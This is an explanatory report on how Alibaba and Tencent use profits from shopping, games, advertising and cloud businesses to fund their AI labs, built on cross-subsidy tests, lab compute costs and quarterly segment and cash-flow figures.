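# How profits from advertising, social media, games and cloud computing pay for frontier AI labs

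## What a cross-subsidy is and how to find one in company accounts

A frontier lab is an organisation, or a unit of a company, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Several of the richest labs belong to companies that earn their profits from other businesses. Alphabet, the owner of Google, earns its profits mainly from search advertising, and Meta from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. ByteDance runs TikTok, Tencent runs video games and the messaging app WeChat, and Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud computing business. The labs these companies own are platform-funded labs. Independent labs, of which OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known, raise money in their own name, first from venture investors and later from large companies, lenders or the stock market.

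A cross-subsidy occurs when a company uses money earned by one of its businesses to cover costs that another does not earn back. There is nothing improper about this, and many new products are funded this way at first. Cross-subsidies are hard to measure because companies do not prepare their accounts for that purpose.

### What a frontier lab costs

Compute, the industry's word for computing power, is a frontier lab's largest expense. It includes specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Labs use it for research and training, which produce a model, and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Staff are the second-largest expense.

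Anthropic's accounts show the costs of a frontier AI lab fairly clearly, because the company has no other business. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the money and hardware behind AI, estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on inference, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. These figures are approximate because Epoch AI worked from press reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026 from the company's own stock-market filing. Revenue was $16.3 billion and the operating loss was $0.7 billion, which implies operating costs of about $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up about 53% of those costs.

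Anthropic's compute bill is growing very quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or 48 cents for each dollar of revenue. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that this rose to 58 cents in the third quarter.

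Electricity seldom has its own line in the accounts, since labs that rent their chips pay for power as part of the rent. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares to the demand of about 1.5 million average American homes. Staff costs are easiest to see at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese labs that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, staff costs made up about 15% of MiniMax's spending in the first nine months of 2025 and 23% of Z.ai's in the first six months.

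Customers cover part of any lab's costs. The rest has to come from a parent company's profits or from money the lab raises itself. Anthropic raised its own money, a total of $141.1 billion by October 2026 according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the filing. No such total exists for a lab funded by a platform company, so outsiders have to reconstruct one.

### Faulhaber's two tests

The economist Gerald Faulhaber gave cross-subsidy its standard definition in 1975, in an article on pricing in public enterprises. The worry at the time concerned monopolies such as telephone companies, which might overcharge callers on one service to hold down the price of another. The definition consists of two tests, and the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, describes them as comparisons of a service's revenue with two different costs:

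- The incremental cost test finds services that receive a subsidy. Take the company's total cost and subtract what the total would be without the service. If the service's revenue does not cover that difference, something else is paying for it.
- The stand-alone cost test finds services that provide a subsidy. Work out what the service would cost in a company that did nothing else. If customers pay more than that, they are paying for other services too.

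Between those limits a service contributes something to shared costs, such as head office, without giving or receiving a subsidy.

In a company that only breaks even, the two tests are equivalent. Let C be the total cost, C′ the cost without the lab, and R the lab's revenue. The other customers then pay C − R in total. If the lab fails the incremental test, R is less than C − C′, so C − R is more than C′. This means the other customers, as a group, pay more than their own services would cost alone.

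Break-even is a fair assumption for a public utility but a poor one for Alphabet or Meta. Their advertisers may well pay more than the stand-alone cost of the advertising service, and they would probably go on doing so if the lab closed, because the surplus is simply profit. So advertisers need not be covering the lab's shortfall, which comes out of money that the company could have paid to shareholders or put into another project. For platform-funded labs, the incremental test is therefore nearly the only useful one.

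In *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, Faulhaber (2005) complained that people had often misunderstood and misapplied his tests over the previous thirty years. Jamison, of the University of Florida's Public Utility Research Center, warns that comparing price with marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, does not fully settle whether a cross-subsidy exists. For example, an AI lab can charge more for an answer than it spends on the chips and electricity to produce it, and still never earn back the cost of training. Anthropic's revenue of about $4.5 billion in 2025 covered its $2.7 billion of inference costs, but not the further $4.1 billion for research and training.

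Testing products one at a time fails in much the same way. Suppose a chatbot and a paid service for programmers run on the same model, which costs 20 to train, and each product earns 5 and costs 3 to run. If the company drops either one, it loses 5 in revenue but saves only 3, because the other still runs on the model. Both products therefore pass the test. But if the company drops both, it loses 10 in revenue and saves 26. It is more sensible to test everything that depends on the lab together.

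### An invented example

A hypothetical company makes a profit of 100 from advertising. It opens an AI lab, which adds costs of 30 and earns 5 from subscriptions. The lab's models also make the advertising more effective, which raises its profit from 100 to 110.

The company's total profit is now 110 + 5 − 30 = 85, so the lab has cost it 15. Accounts that treated the lab as a separate business would show a loss of 25, because they would credit the extra 10 to advertising. But the true transfer is 15, because if the company closed the lab, it would save 30 but lose 5 from subscribers and 10 from advertisers.

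Most of the argument about real companies is over that 10, which nobody can observe directly. It is the difference between today's advertising profit and what the profit would have been without the lab. The profit without the lab can be quite different from last year's profit. If a search engine's users would otherwise have moved to a rival's chatbot, the lab could be worth 10 even if advertising profit stayed flat. It could even be worth 25, which would leave no cross-subsidy. The lab's contribution can also be overestimated. The company's advertising engineers might have made the same improvement without a frontier lab. Or the lab's chatbot may draw people away from pages that carry advertisements, which would make the transfer larger than the lab's own loss.

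The 30 is also less certain than it looks, because a parent company can value an hour of chip time at what it costs to provide or at what an outside customer would pay. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that Google's in-house chips cost it less than half the price of comparable Nvidia chips rented in the cloud. Where customers are waiting for capacity, the rental price seems the better measure, since the company gives up that rent by keeping the chips for its lab.

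Any estimate of a cross-subsidy will therefore be rough. Berg and Weisman, who had telephone companies in mind, preferred a rough figure for the right cost to a precise figure for the wrong one. Their preference also makes sense for company accounts, where the precise figures mostly measure something other than the right cost.

### Reading the accounts

Four terms do most of the work:

- Operating cash flow is the cash a company's businesses bring in after running costs and before capital expenditure.
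- Capital expenditure is money spent on things that last for years, here mostly data centres, chips and servers.
- Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. Some companies subtract further items, such as repayments on leases, so the figures are not always comparable.
- A segment is a part of a company whose revenue and profit the company reports separately.

A purchase can affect a company's cash and profit very differently. If a company buys a server for 60 and expects it to last six years, free cash flow drops by 60 immediately. Profit drops by only 10 each year, because accountants spread the cost over the server's life, which is called depreciation.

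| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash paid for the server | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Charge against profit | 10 | 10 | 60 |

Over six years, the cash paid for a server equals the total charged against profit, but during a building boom a company's spending can stay far above its charges for a long time. If the company doubles its purchases each year, it pays 60, then 120, then 240, while the charges against profit are 10, then 30, then 70. By the third year it is spending more than three times what its profit figure reflects. This is how a company can report record profits while its free cash flow shrinks towards nothing. The gap matters at the current scale because capital expenditure now takes most of the operating profit of the large cloud companies leading the build-out, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The six-year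 lifespan is also a judgement. If the server turns out to be obsolete after four years, the yearly charge should have been 15.

A lab that rents servers under an ordinary cloud contract has no such delay, because it records the rent as a running cost straight away. Comparing Anthropic's profit with that of a company that owns its chips is therefore a little unfair to Anthropic, at least while both are growing.

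An AI lab seldom fits neatly into one of a company's reported segments, because segments follow the way managers organise the company. The company may report the lab's researchers under head-office costs, its chips under the cloud segment and its chatbot's subscription revenue under the segment that sells advertising. Outsiders then see several totals, each of which combines part of the lab with much else.

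### Why capital expenditure is not training cost

Headlines about AI spending usually quote capital expenditure, which covers much more than training models. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's total for the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion and noted that part of it goes to future capacity and the upkeep of existing systems. New chips also take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that only about 69% of the AI chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running.

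Once running, the chips do many jobs. Alphabet's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2025 went to Google Cloud, which rents computing to outside customers. That half also contains some of the lab's work, because businesses reach Gemini, Google's main family of models, through the cloud service. The other half serves Google's own products, its advertising systems and the research of Google DeepMind, its lab. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind and its models took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

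0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

The plausible range is 32% to 67%. For Meta, the same method puts the lab's share of the company's running chips at about 52%, with a range of 33% to 81%. Most of the rest go to the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI acknowledges that both estimates involve a lot of guesswork, and the ranges are more reliable than the midpoints.

At the end of 2025, Google owned computing power equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and DeepMind used the equivalent of about 1.6 million. OpenAI used slightly more, about 1.7 million, but owned almost none. The two estimates of use overlap so much that either lab could have used more. Epoch AI thinks the five labs with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

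A lab's share of the chips is still not its training cost, because it includes inference, the everyday use of finished models. The best recent estimates of the split are for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and training that year, while Anthropic's figures work out at about 60% for research and training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. That was roughly three quarters of its total cloud bill of $6.8 billion.

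Most of the remaining spending goes to experiments. Denain and Wu compared what three labs spent on research and training compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs that produced their released models. At OpenAI, those runs accounted for about $500 million of the $5 billion spent on research and training compute. The rest went to smaller-scale trials, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released.

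| Lab | Research and training, as a share of compute spending | Final training runs, as a share of research and training compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 74% in 2024, about 50% in 2025 | 9.6% |
| Anthropic | about 60% in 2025 | no estimate |
| MiniMax | about 79% in January–September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | about 95% in January–June 2025 | 12.3% |

The two Chinese labs had few paying users at the time, which probably explains why so little of their compute went to inference. Half to three fifths is a better guide for a leading lab with many users, and the fall at OpenAI suggests that the share shrinks as the number of users grows.

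If DeepMind split its compute as OpenAI did, research and training would occupy about 23% of Google's running AI chips, and final training runs about 2%. The ratios are OpenAI's and the estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude, but they suggest how badly a headline about capital expenditure can mislead.

### In what sense the money is hidden

Listed platform companies publish their capital expenditure every quarter, and their executives talk about AI spending at length. But the financing of each company's lab stays hidden because it happens inside a single set of accounts.

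An independent lab that needs more money has to find someone outside the company who will agree to a price. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November to sell shares to the public, offered 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each. Investors could read about the company's costs and its risk factors, which filled 94 pages by Parekh's count, and decline to buy. When a platform-funded lab needs more money, head office moves it from another business through what economists call an internal capital market, and no outsider has to agree.

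Meta's AI lab has no market price of its own, because investors can't buy or sell it separately from the rest of the company. Someone who thinks the lab is a waste of money can only sell shares in Meta as a whole, including its advertising business, so the share price reflects investors' opinions of both.

Some platform money also goes to independent labs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and Forlini notes that they also rent it chips and buy its models. These dealings are complicated, but they are between separate companies that had to agree on terms, and Anthropic had to disclose them to prospective shareholders.

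## Alibaba: an AI lab with its own line in the accounts

Alibaba owns Taobao and Tmall, two of China's largest shopping platforms, and a cloud business that leads the country's market for AI computing. Its lab trains the Qwen family of models. Of the five platform companies, Alibaba comes closest to publishing its lab's loss as a single number. In its results for the quarter ended 30 June 2026, it introduced a segment called "AI Labs and Applications" (Alibaba Group, 2026). The segment combines the model labs with the Qwen app (a consumer chatbot) and QwenWork (an AI assistant for office work). Alibaba had previously reported all three under "All others", together with maps, films, video games and health care. Tencent's nearest equivalent is two profit figures, with and without its new AI products.

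### The lab's loss and who covers it

*云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that the segment had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan and an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) in the quarter ended 30 September 2026. The loss was 3.4 billion yuan a year earlier and 13.9 billion in the previous quarter. Revenue and loss together imply costs of about 14.9 billion yuan ($2.2 billion), so customers paid for roughly 30% of what the lab and its apps cost, down from about 46% a year earlier. These costs are small for a frontier lab. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute alone in the same three months.

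Alibaba attributed the larger loss to more investment in AI capabilities and the cost of running the Qwen app. The segment figures don't show how much went to research, marketing or safety work.

The table gives adjusted profit for each part of the company, in billions of yuan. Some figures for September 2025 are calculated from growth rates. "Everything else" includes head office and adjustments between segments.

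| Quarter ended | AI lab and apps | Cloud and chips | E-commerce | Everything else | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | −3.2 | 2.4 | 40.0 | −0.3 | 38.8 |
| September 2025 | −3.4 | 4.0 | 11.3 | −2.8 | 9.1 |
| June 2026 | −13.9 | 5.6 | 39.7 | −4.2 | 27.3 |
| September 2026 | −10.5 | 8.8 | 38.9 | −4.6 | 32.6 |

In the latest quarter, the cloud segment made a profit of 8.8 billion yuan, while the lab lost 10.5 billion. E-commerce, the only other segment with a substantial profit, had to cover the 1.7 billion difference and the 4.6 billion lost elsewhere. It also had to supply most of the profit available for new data centres.

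The shortfall had been 8.2 billion one quarter earlier. Another quarter of similar progress would let the cloud segment cover the whole loss, as it did in September 2025, when the lab cost much less. The lab would still receive a cross-subsidy, but from Alibaba's cloud customers instead of the merchants who advertise on Taobao.

### What the sum leaves out

Alibaba's adjusted EBITA is profit before interest, tax and amortisation (the gradual write-down of assets such as acquired brands). It also leaves out some write-downs and share-based pay, so the lab's loss probably excludes part of what Alibaba pays its AI researchers. The amount can't be very large, because non-cash share-based pay for the entire group was only 3.0 billion yuan in the June quarter.

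Net profit would be a much worse guide. It was 64.4 billion yuan in the September quarter, but 凤凰网财经's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) reports that net interest and investment income was 73.3 billion. Most of the increase in that income came from changes in the value of shares Alibaba holds in other companies, which have little to do with its shops or its lab.

Depreciation matters more because, although adjusted EBITA includes it, the charges lag far behind the spending. In the June quarter Alibaba's depreciation was roughly 12 billion yuan, judging by the gap between its profit measures before and after that charge. Its capital expenditure was 67.7 billion, almost six times as much. As Alibaba starts depreciating the new servers, its cloud segment will have to grow faster to keep its present margin.

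The sum also leaves out whatever the lab earns for the rest of Alibaba. By August 2026, 250 million people had tried AI-assisted shopping through the Qwen app, according to Alibaba Group. When they buy something, the e-commerce business presumably gets the commission, while the lab bears the cost of running the chatbot. The cloud segment also benefits, since businesses use Qwen models through it. In August Alibaba let anyone download the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the numbers that make up the trained model. A company that takes the free model may still rent Alibaba's servers to run it.

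If these benefits are large, closing the lab would save Alibaba much less than 10.5 billion yuan a quarter. There is little sign of them so far in the shopping figures. Alibaba's advertising fees and commissions from Taobao and Tmall merchants fell 5% in the September quarter, or rose 1% after adjusting for a change in how it records subsidies. 饶 reports that several merchants complained that the platform's AI tools produced distorted pictures and unusable text. Sales might still have been worse without the AI features.

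### What the lab pays for computing

Alibaba's cloud unit supplies computing to the company's own lab and rents it to outside customers. The unit's revenue rose 53% in the September quarter to 61.0 billion yuan, including 17.9 billion from AI-related products. Revenue from outside customers rose 64%. Alibaba attributed the growth partly to AI labs' demand for training and inference, and partly to customers in industries such as cars, finance and biotechnology. Some of those labs compete with Alibaba's Qwen models, which their payments help to fund.

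A transfer price is what one part of a company charges another. The transfer price between Alibaba's cloud segment and its AI lab determines how much of the cost of Qwen appears as the lab's loss and how much as lower cloud profit. In its June-quarter announcement, Alibaba combines all trade between segments into one deduction of 18.3 billion yuan from revenue. That total includes dealings unrelated to AI, and an outsider can't work out from it what the lab paid for an hour of chip time.

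Suppose, purely for illustration, that the lab paid the cloud unit 8 billion yuan in the September quarter for computing that cost 6 billion to provide. If the cloud unit had charged only its costs, the results would have looked like this:

| Billions of yuan | Lab pays 8 | Lab pays 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's adjusted loss | −10.5 | −8.5 |
| Cloud segment's adjusted profit | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| The two together | −1.7 | −1.7 |

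The lab's loss changes by 2 billion yuan, but the shortfall that shopping has to cover stays the same, because the cloud unit's revenue falls by whatever the lab saves. The 1.7 billion figure is therefore more reliable than the 10.5 billion one.

It still depends on counting the lab and the cloud unit as one business, which makes the lab look better than it should if the cloud unit would have done well without it. To work out what the lab itself costs Alibaba, it seems right to value the chips it uses at the market rent, since Alibaba describes demand as strong and growing and chips are scarce in China. The extra cost would be little more than electricity only if the chips would otherwise sit idle. If the lab paid less than the market rent, it would cost Alibaba more than its reported loss suggests.

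The cloud unit's outside sales grew faster than its total sales, so its sales to the rest of Alibaba must have grown by less than 53%. Over the same year, the lab segment's costs rose by about 134%. The lab may have spent most of the increase on staff, marketing or computing from other suppliers, or other parts of Alibaba may have cut their own use of the cloud. A low or falling transfer price could also explain the difference.

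### The food-delivery war

As well as the lab, Alibaba was funding its instant retail business, which delivers meals and groceries within about an hour. In 2025 Alibaba, Meituan and JD.com competed for this market by subsidising orders. In its results for September 2025, Alibaba Group described an "investment phase" that covered both AI and instant retail.

Alibaba doesn't publish its loss on instant retail. *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026) puts the loss for the September quarter of 2025 at 35 billion yuan in one passage and 30 billion in another, and the loss for the same quarter of 2026 at about 10 billion. The segment accounts support an estimate of that size. E-commerce profit fell by almost 29 billion yuan between the June and September quarters of 2025, then recovered to 38.9 billion by the September quarter of 2026. Alibaba attributed the recovery mainly to smaller losses in instant retail.

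The lab's loss barely changed at the peak of the price war, going from 3.2 billion yuan in one quarter to 3.4 billion in the next. It grew to 13.9 billion by June 2026, after the subsidies had started to come down. That looks like head office moving money from one project to another, and 王 describes the year as a turn from going all in on delivery to all in on AI. E-commerce profit rose by 27.5 billion yuan between the two September quarters, enough to cover the increases of 7.1 billion in the lab's loss and about 19 billion in capital expenditure.

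Those amounts mix profit with cash, though, and their near match is partly luck. A simpler explanation for the timing is that Alibaba launched the Qwen app in November 2025 and spent aggressively early in 2026 to win users, so the lab's costs would probably have jumped even without the price war. Some of the AI spending also came earlier. Morningstar, an investment research firm, blamed the weak September 2025 profit on heavier spending on AI models and apps as well as on delivery losses.

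Instant retail still competes with the AI lab for Alibaba's money. Wang estimates that it loses roughly as much each quarter as the lab does. Jiang Fan, who runs Alibaba's e-commerce business, aims to halve that loss next year and make a profit in the financial year ending March 2029. If he succeeds, Alibaba will have several billion yuan more each quarter for other uses.

### Where internal money ran short

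Even with e-commerce profits restored, Alibaba's businesses don't bring in enough cash to pay for its data centres. In the September quarter, operating cash flow was 15.7 billion yuan and capital expenditure was 50.5 billion, according to 陈 (2026), in *阿里最新财报*. Operating cash flow therefore covered less than a third of capital expenditure. Free cash flow, after small adjustments by Alibaba, was −34.5 billion. Advance payments from cloud customers kept the outflow from being larger.

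| Billions of yuan | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 22.9 | 15.7 |
| Capital expenditure | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow, as Alibaba reports it | −44.7 | −34.5 |

Alibaba announced the plan behind this spending in February 2025. It would spend more than 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten years. By 王's count, capital expenditure passed 244 billion yuan in the first six quarters, about 64% of the budget in half the planned time. Alibaba has since said it will spend far more than 380 billion yuan over three to five years.

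In August 2026 Alibaba sold HK$80 billion (about 69 billion yuan) of new shares and said all the money would go to AI, mainly infrastructure. That is enough to cover two quarters of cash outflow at the September rate. The company held 474.5 billion yuan in cash and similar investments at the end of June, but that was 46 billion less than three months earlier, and it had taken out 11 billion in net bank loans during the quarter. Selling shares let it keep building without using up its cash so quickly.

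To sell the shares, Alibaba had to persuade outside investors, as an independent lab does, but those investors bought a stake in the whole company, including its shops and delivery business. Raising the same amount again would now dilute existing shareholders more, because Alibaba's share price was about 43% lower at the time of its November results than at the start of the year.

Alibaba has other ways to raise money. In August it agreed to sell its games business, Lingxi, reportedly for more than $1.5 billion. It is also preparing a separate stock-market listing for T-Head, its chip-design unit, which would bring in investors who want a stake in the chip business but not in Alibaba's shopping business. The listing does not include the AI lab.

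Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in November that spending would be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and that he expected positive cash flow in the second half of 2028. Alibaba therefore expects to need its savings or outside funding for nearly two more years. Wu also said that spending on AI computing should pay for itself within three years, a forecast that assumes customers will use the new capacity almost as soon as it is ready.

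### Fewer chips than planned

On the same call, Wu said that Alibaba might lower its long-term target for data centres, as 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports. The target was more than 20 gigawatts of capacity worldwide by 2032, over ten times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Capital expenditure might fall along with the target. Wu's stated reason was a sharp change in government policies on computing in several regions. The United States had announced new controls on chip exports three days earlier. Wu also cut the growth target for cloud revenue in the next financial year from 50% to between 30% and 45%.

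Wu described a shortage of chips, and there is no particular reason to doubt him, since the same rules affect other Chinese buyers. But building less would also ease the pressure on cash, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision. 财新's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects to rely mainly on T-Head for additional AI computing after 2027 and will invest heavily to expand production. Qwen is already training its next generation of models on T-Head chips, so some of the money Alibaba saves on imported chips will go into making its own.

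## Tencent: profit reported with and without the new AI products

Tencent does not report its AI lab as a separate segment. It includes revenue from WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work, in its cloud business, and it records research spending under general and administrative expenses. Its segments show where the money comes from. The 2025 figures below are in billions of yuan and come from Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026).

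| Business | Revenue, 2025 | Gross profit, 2025 | Gross profit, September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games, social networks and video | 369.3 | 222.3 | 63.0 |
| Advertising | 145.0 | 83.4 | 22.6 |
| Payments, loans and cloud | 229.4 | 116.6 | 31.6 |
| Other | 8.1 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| Total | 751.8 | 422.6 | 115.9 |

Gross profit is revenue after the direct costs of a service but before the costs of research, marketing and head office. Games alone brought in 241.6 billion yuan, almost a third of Tencent's revenue. In the same announcement, published in March 2026, Tencent in effect described a cross-subsidy when it said that its core businesses "provide us with the resources to fund our increasing investments in AI".

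### Two profit figures

Tencent reports its adjusted operating profit with and without what it calls new AI products. These are mainly the Hy family of models, the Yuanbao chatbot, the programming assistant CodeBuddy, WorkBuddy, and Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat. In the quarter ended 30 September 2026, the profit was 68.1 billion yuan with them and 83.3 billion without. The new products therefore lost about 15.2 billion yuan ($2.3 billion), or 18% of what the rest of the company earned. Alibaba's AI segment lost 10.5 billion yuan in the same quarter, though the two companies don't count the same things.

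In the next table, the 2025 figures that exclude AI products are estimates calculated from the growth rates Tencent published in 2026. All amounts are in billions of yuan.

| Quarter ended | Adjusted operating profit | Without new AI products | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 69.3 | about 72 | about 3 |
| June 2025 | 69.2 | about 72 | about 3 |
| September 2025 | 72.6 | about 77 | about 4.5 |
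| December 2025 | 69.5 | about 77 | about 7 |
| March 2026 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 8.8 |
| June 2026 | 75.6 | 86.1 | 10.5 |
| September 2026 | 68.1 | 83.3 | 15.2 |

According to *买算力烧穿现金流，腾讯这次真急了* (周, 2026), Tencent's managers expected in March 2026 that profit growth in the existing businesses would cover the extra spending on new AI products. It did for two quarters. In the March quarter, the existing businesses earned about 12 billion yuan more than a year earlier, while the loss on AI products grew by about 6 billion, and the June quarter was similar. But in the September quarter, the existing businesses earned only about 6 billion more and the AI loss grew by almost 11 billion, so total profit fell by 6%.

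Slower growth in Tencent's older businesses affected total profit about as much as the AI spending did. If those businesses had added another 12 billion in profit, the total would still have risen slightly. *腾讯日赚近7亿元，股价跌回去年初* (凤凰网财经, 2026) reports that the bank UBS had expected profit excluding the AI spending to grow 13%. It grew 8%.

Research and development probably explains most of the increase in the AI loss. Tencent's spending on it rose by about 9.5 billion yuan over the year, to 32.4 billion, although some of that went to the older businesses. Marketing is a less likely cause, since Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the company had cut its spending on the Yuanbao chatbot, which had fallen short of expectations, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026).

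### What the 15.2 billion includes

The comparison resembles Faulhaber's incremental cost test but isn't identical to it. Tencent removes the new products' revenues, costs and expenses, according to a footnote in its *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended 31 March 2026* (2026). It doesn't estimate what games and advertising would have earned if the lab had never existed. In the invented example of the advertising company, this method would give the lab's separate loss of 25, not the true transfer of 15.

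The figure is a net loss, and Tencent doesn't publish the revenue or loss of any single product, so outsiders can't tell how much customers pay towards the cost. However, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026) reports that revenue from one product, WorkBuddy, over seven days in November 2026 was equivalent to more than $500 million a year. That is roughly 0.8 billion yuan a quarter, and the September quarter's figure was probably lower because WorkBuddy was growing fast. UBS put Tencent's AI operating spending for the quarter at about 16 billion yuan, which would also imply that customers cover very little of it.

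The 15.2 billion leaves out several costs:

- Adjusted profit excludes share-based pay. Tencent's came to 6.5 billion yuan for the whole group in the March quarter, and its AI researchers presumably received some of that.
- As at Alibaba, depreciation lags far behind purchases. Tencent charged 12.0 billion yuan on property and equipment in the September quarter, when its capital expenditure was 81.4 billion.
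- AI that Tencent uses to choose advertisements or recommend videos belongs to the older businesses, along with the servers it runs on.

Tencent also doesn't explain how it divides shared costs. WeChat, cloud customers and the new products can all use the Hy models, so Tencent has to decide how much of the training cost to assign to each. Outsiders can avoid this problem at Alibaba by combining the lab's results with the cloud unit's, but Tencent publishes no operating profit for its cloud business.

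Tencent has also changed the list of AI products. The May list included QClaw, but by November Tencent had replaced it with Xiaowei and added the word "mainly" to the footnote. These changes probably matter little for the trend, since the loss roughly tripled in a year, but small movements between quarters may not mean much.

### From restraint to heavy spending

Tencent's capital expenditure was 13.0 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2025, down 24% from a year earlier. Lau attributed the fall to a shortage of AI chips and denied any change of strategy, according to *Tencent's Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* (Zhang and Zheng, 2025). He added that Tencent had enough advanced chips for its current training runs. The shortage mainly held back cloud sales to outside customers. iTiger's *Tencent Posts Strong Profit, Revenue Growth on Game Demand, AI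 Push* reports that Citi analysts thought the low spending was the only possible disappointment in the results.

Spending then rose every quarter, to 19.6 billion yuan, 31.9 billion, 52.8 billion and 81.4 billion in the September quarter of 2026. Spending in the first nine months of 2026 was 166.2 billion yuan, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

Lau said in November 2026 that Tencent was spending more to build the infrastructure for launching new AI businesses, and that it could keep using this infrastructure for years afterwards to train models and answer requests. Ma Huateng, the chairman, called the investment a matter of life and death. Part of the increase in spending also comes from high prices. Lau said that equipment was expensive in 2026 and would stay so in 2027, as Yicai's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports.

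Chip supply alone probably doesn't explain the change. If Tencent had enough chips for its own training in late 2025, its plans then must have been much smaller. Lau has since said the company wasn't sure it could produce a valuable model until the Hy series came out and people began to use it heavily. By his account, Tencent held back partly because it doubted its own lab, and the early success of Hy and WorkBuddy removed that doubt.

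Chips are scarce again after new American restrictions. Lau said the restrictions had reduced the advanced computing capacity that Tencent could rent or build overseas, so its next model might take longer. He expected Chinese chips to be good enough for inference.

### How the cash ran out

Tencent made an adjusted operating profit of 68.1 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, but its free cash flow was −69.1 billion yuan. Tencent calculates free cash flow by subtracting payments for media content and leases as well as capital expenditure. The items in the first column below come from 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026). The second column adds back Tencent's prepayments for computing.

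| Billions of yuan | As reported | Without prepayments |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 2.6 | 88.6 |
| Payments for capital expenditure | −65.1 | −65.1 |
| Payments for media content | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| Lease payments | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Free cash flow | −69.1 | 16.9 |

Tencent published its free cash flow with and without the prepayments, but not the amount of the prepayments. The difference implies prepayments of about 86.0 billion yuan, more than the quarter's entire capital expenditure. Tencent said they would support upgrades to the Hy models, inference for WorkBuddy, AI features in its other products and the needs of cloud customers, so only part of the money is for the lab.

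The capital expenditure line shows 65.1 billion because it counts cash paid during the quarter. The 81.4 billion figure counts spending when Tencent incurs it, which can be before or after it pays. A year earlier, payments were the larger figure, at 20 billion compared with 13.0 billion of reported spending. iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves* attributes that gap to suppliers' usual 60-day payment terms.

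Prepayments reduce cash at once but reduce profit only as Tencent uses the computing. If the 86 billion yuan covered, for illustration, three years of computing, the charge against profit would be about 7 billion yuan a quarter, nearly half the present loss on new AI products.

Neither free cash flow figure represents a normal quarter, because the −69.1 billion includes the full cost of future computing and the 16.9 billion leaves it out. Under the same three-year assumption, subtracting 7 billion from the 16.9 billion would leave about 10 billion, still well below the 58.5 billion that Tencent (2025) reported for a year earlier.

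James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said that prepayments had been abnormally high for two quarters and would now decline because the company had signed the long-term contracts it wanted. Tencent may even get some of the money back, as 韦 (2026), in *腾讯：现金资本支出已经处于峰值水平，预计会开始回落*, reports that some prepaid contracts had been cancelled because circumstances had changed. Capital expenditure payments, however, should stay near their peak through 2027.

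### What shareholders gave up

At the end of March 2026 Tencent had 146.9 billion yuan more in cash and deposits than it owed in borrowings. By the end of September it owed 13.7 billion yuan more than it held. AI spending was only part of the reason. The board had also recommended paying a dividend of HK$5.30 a share in June, up from HK$4.50 the year before, and the payment would have cost around 40 billion yuan.

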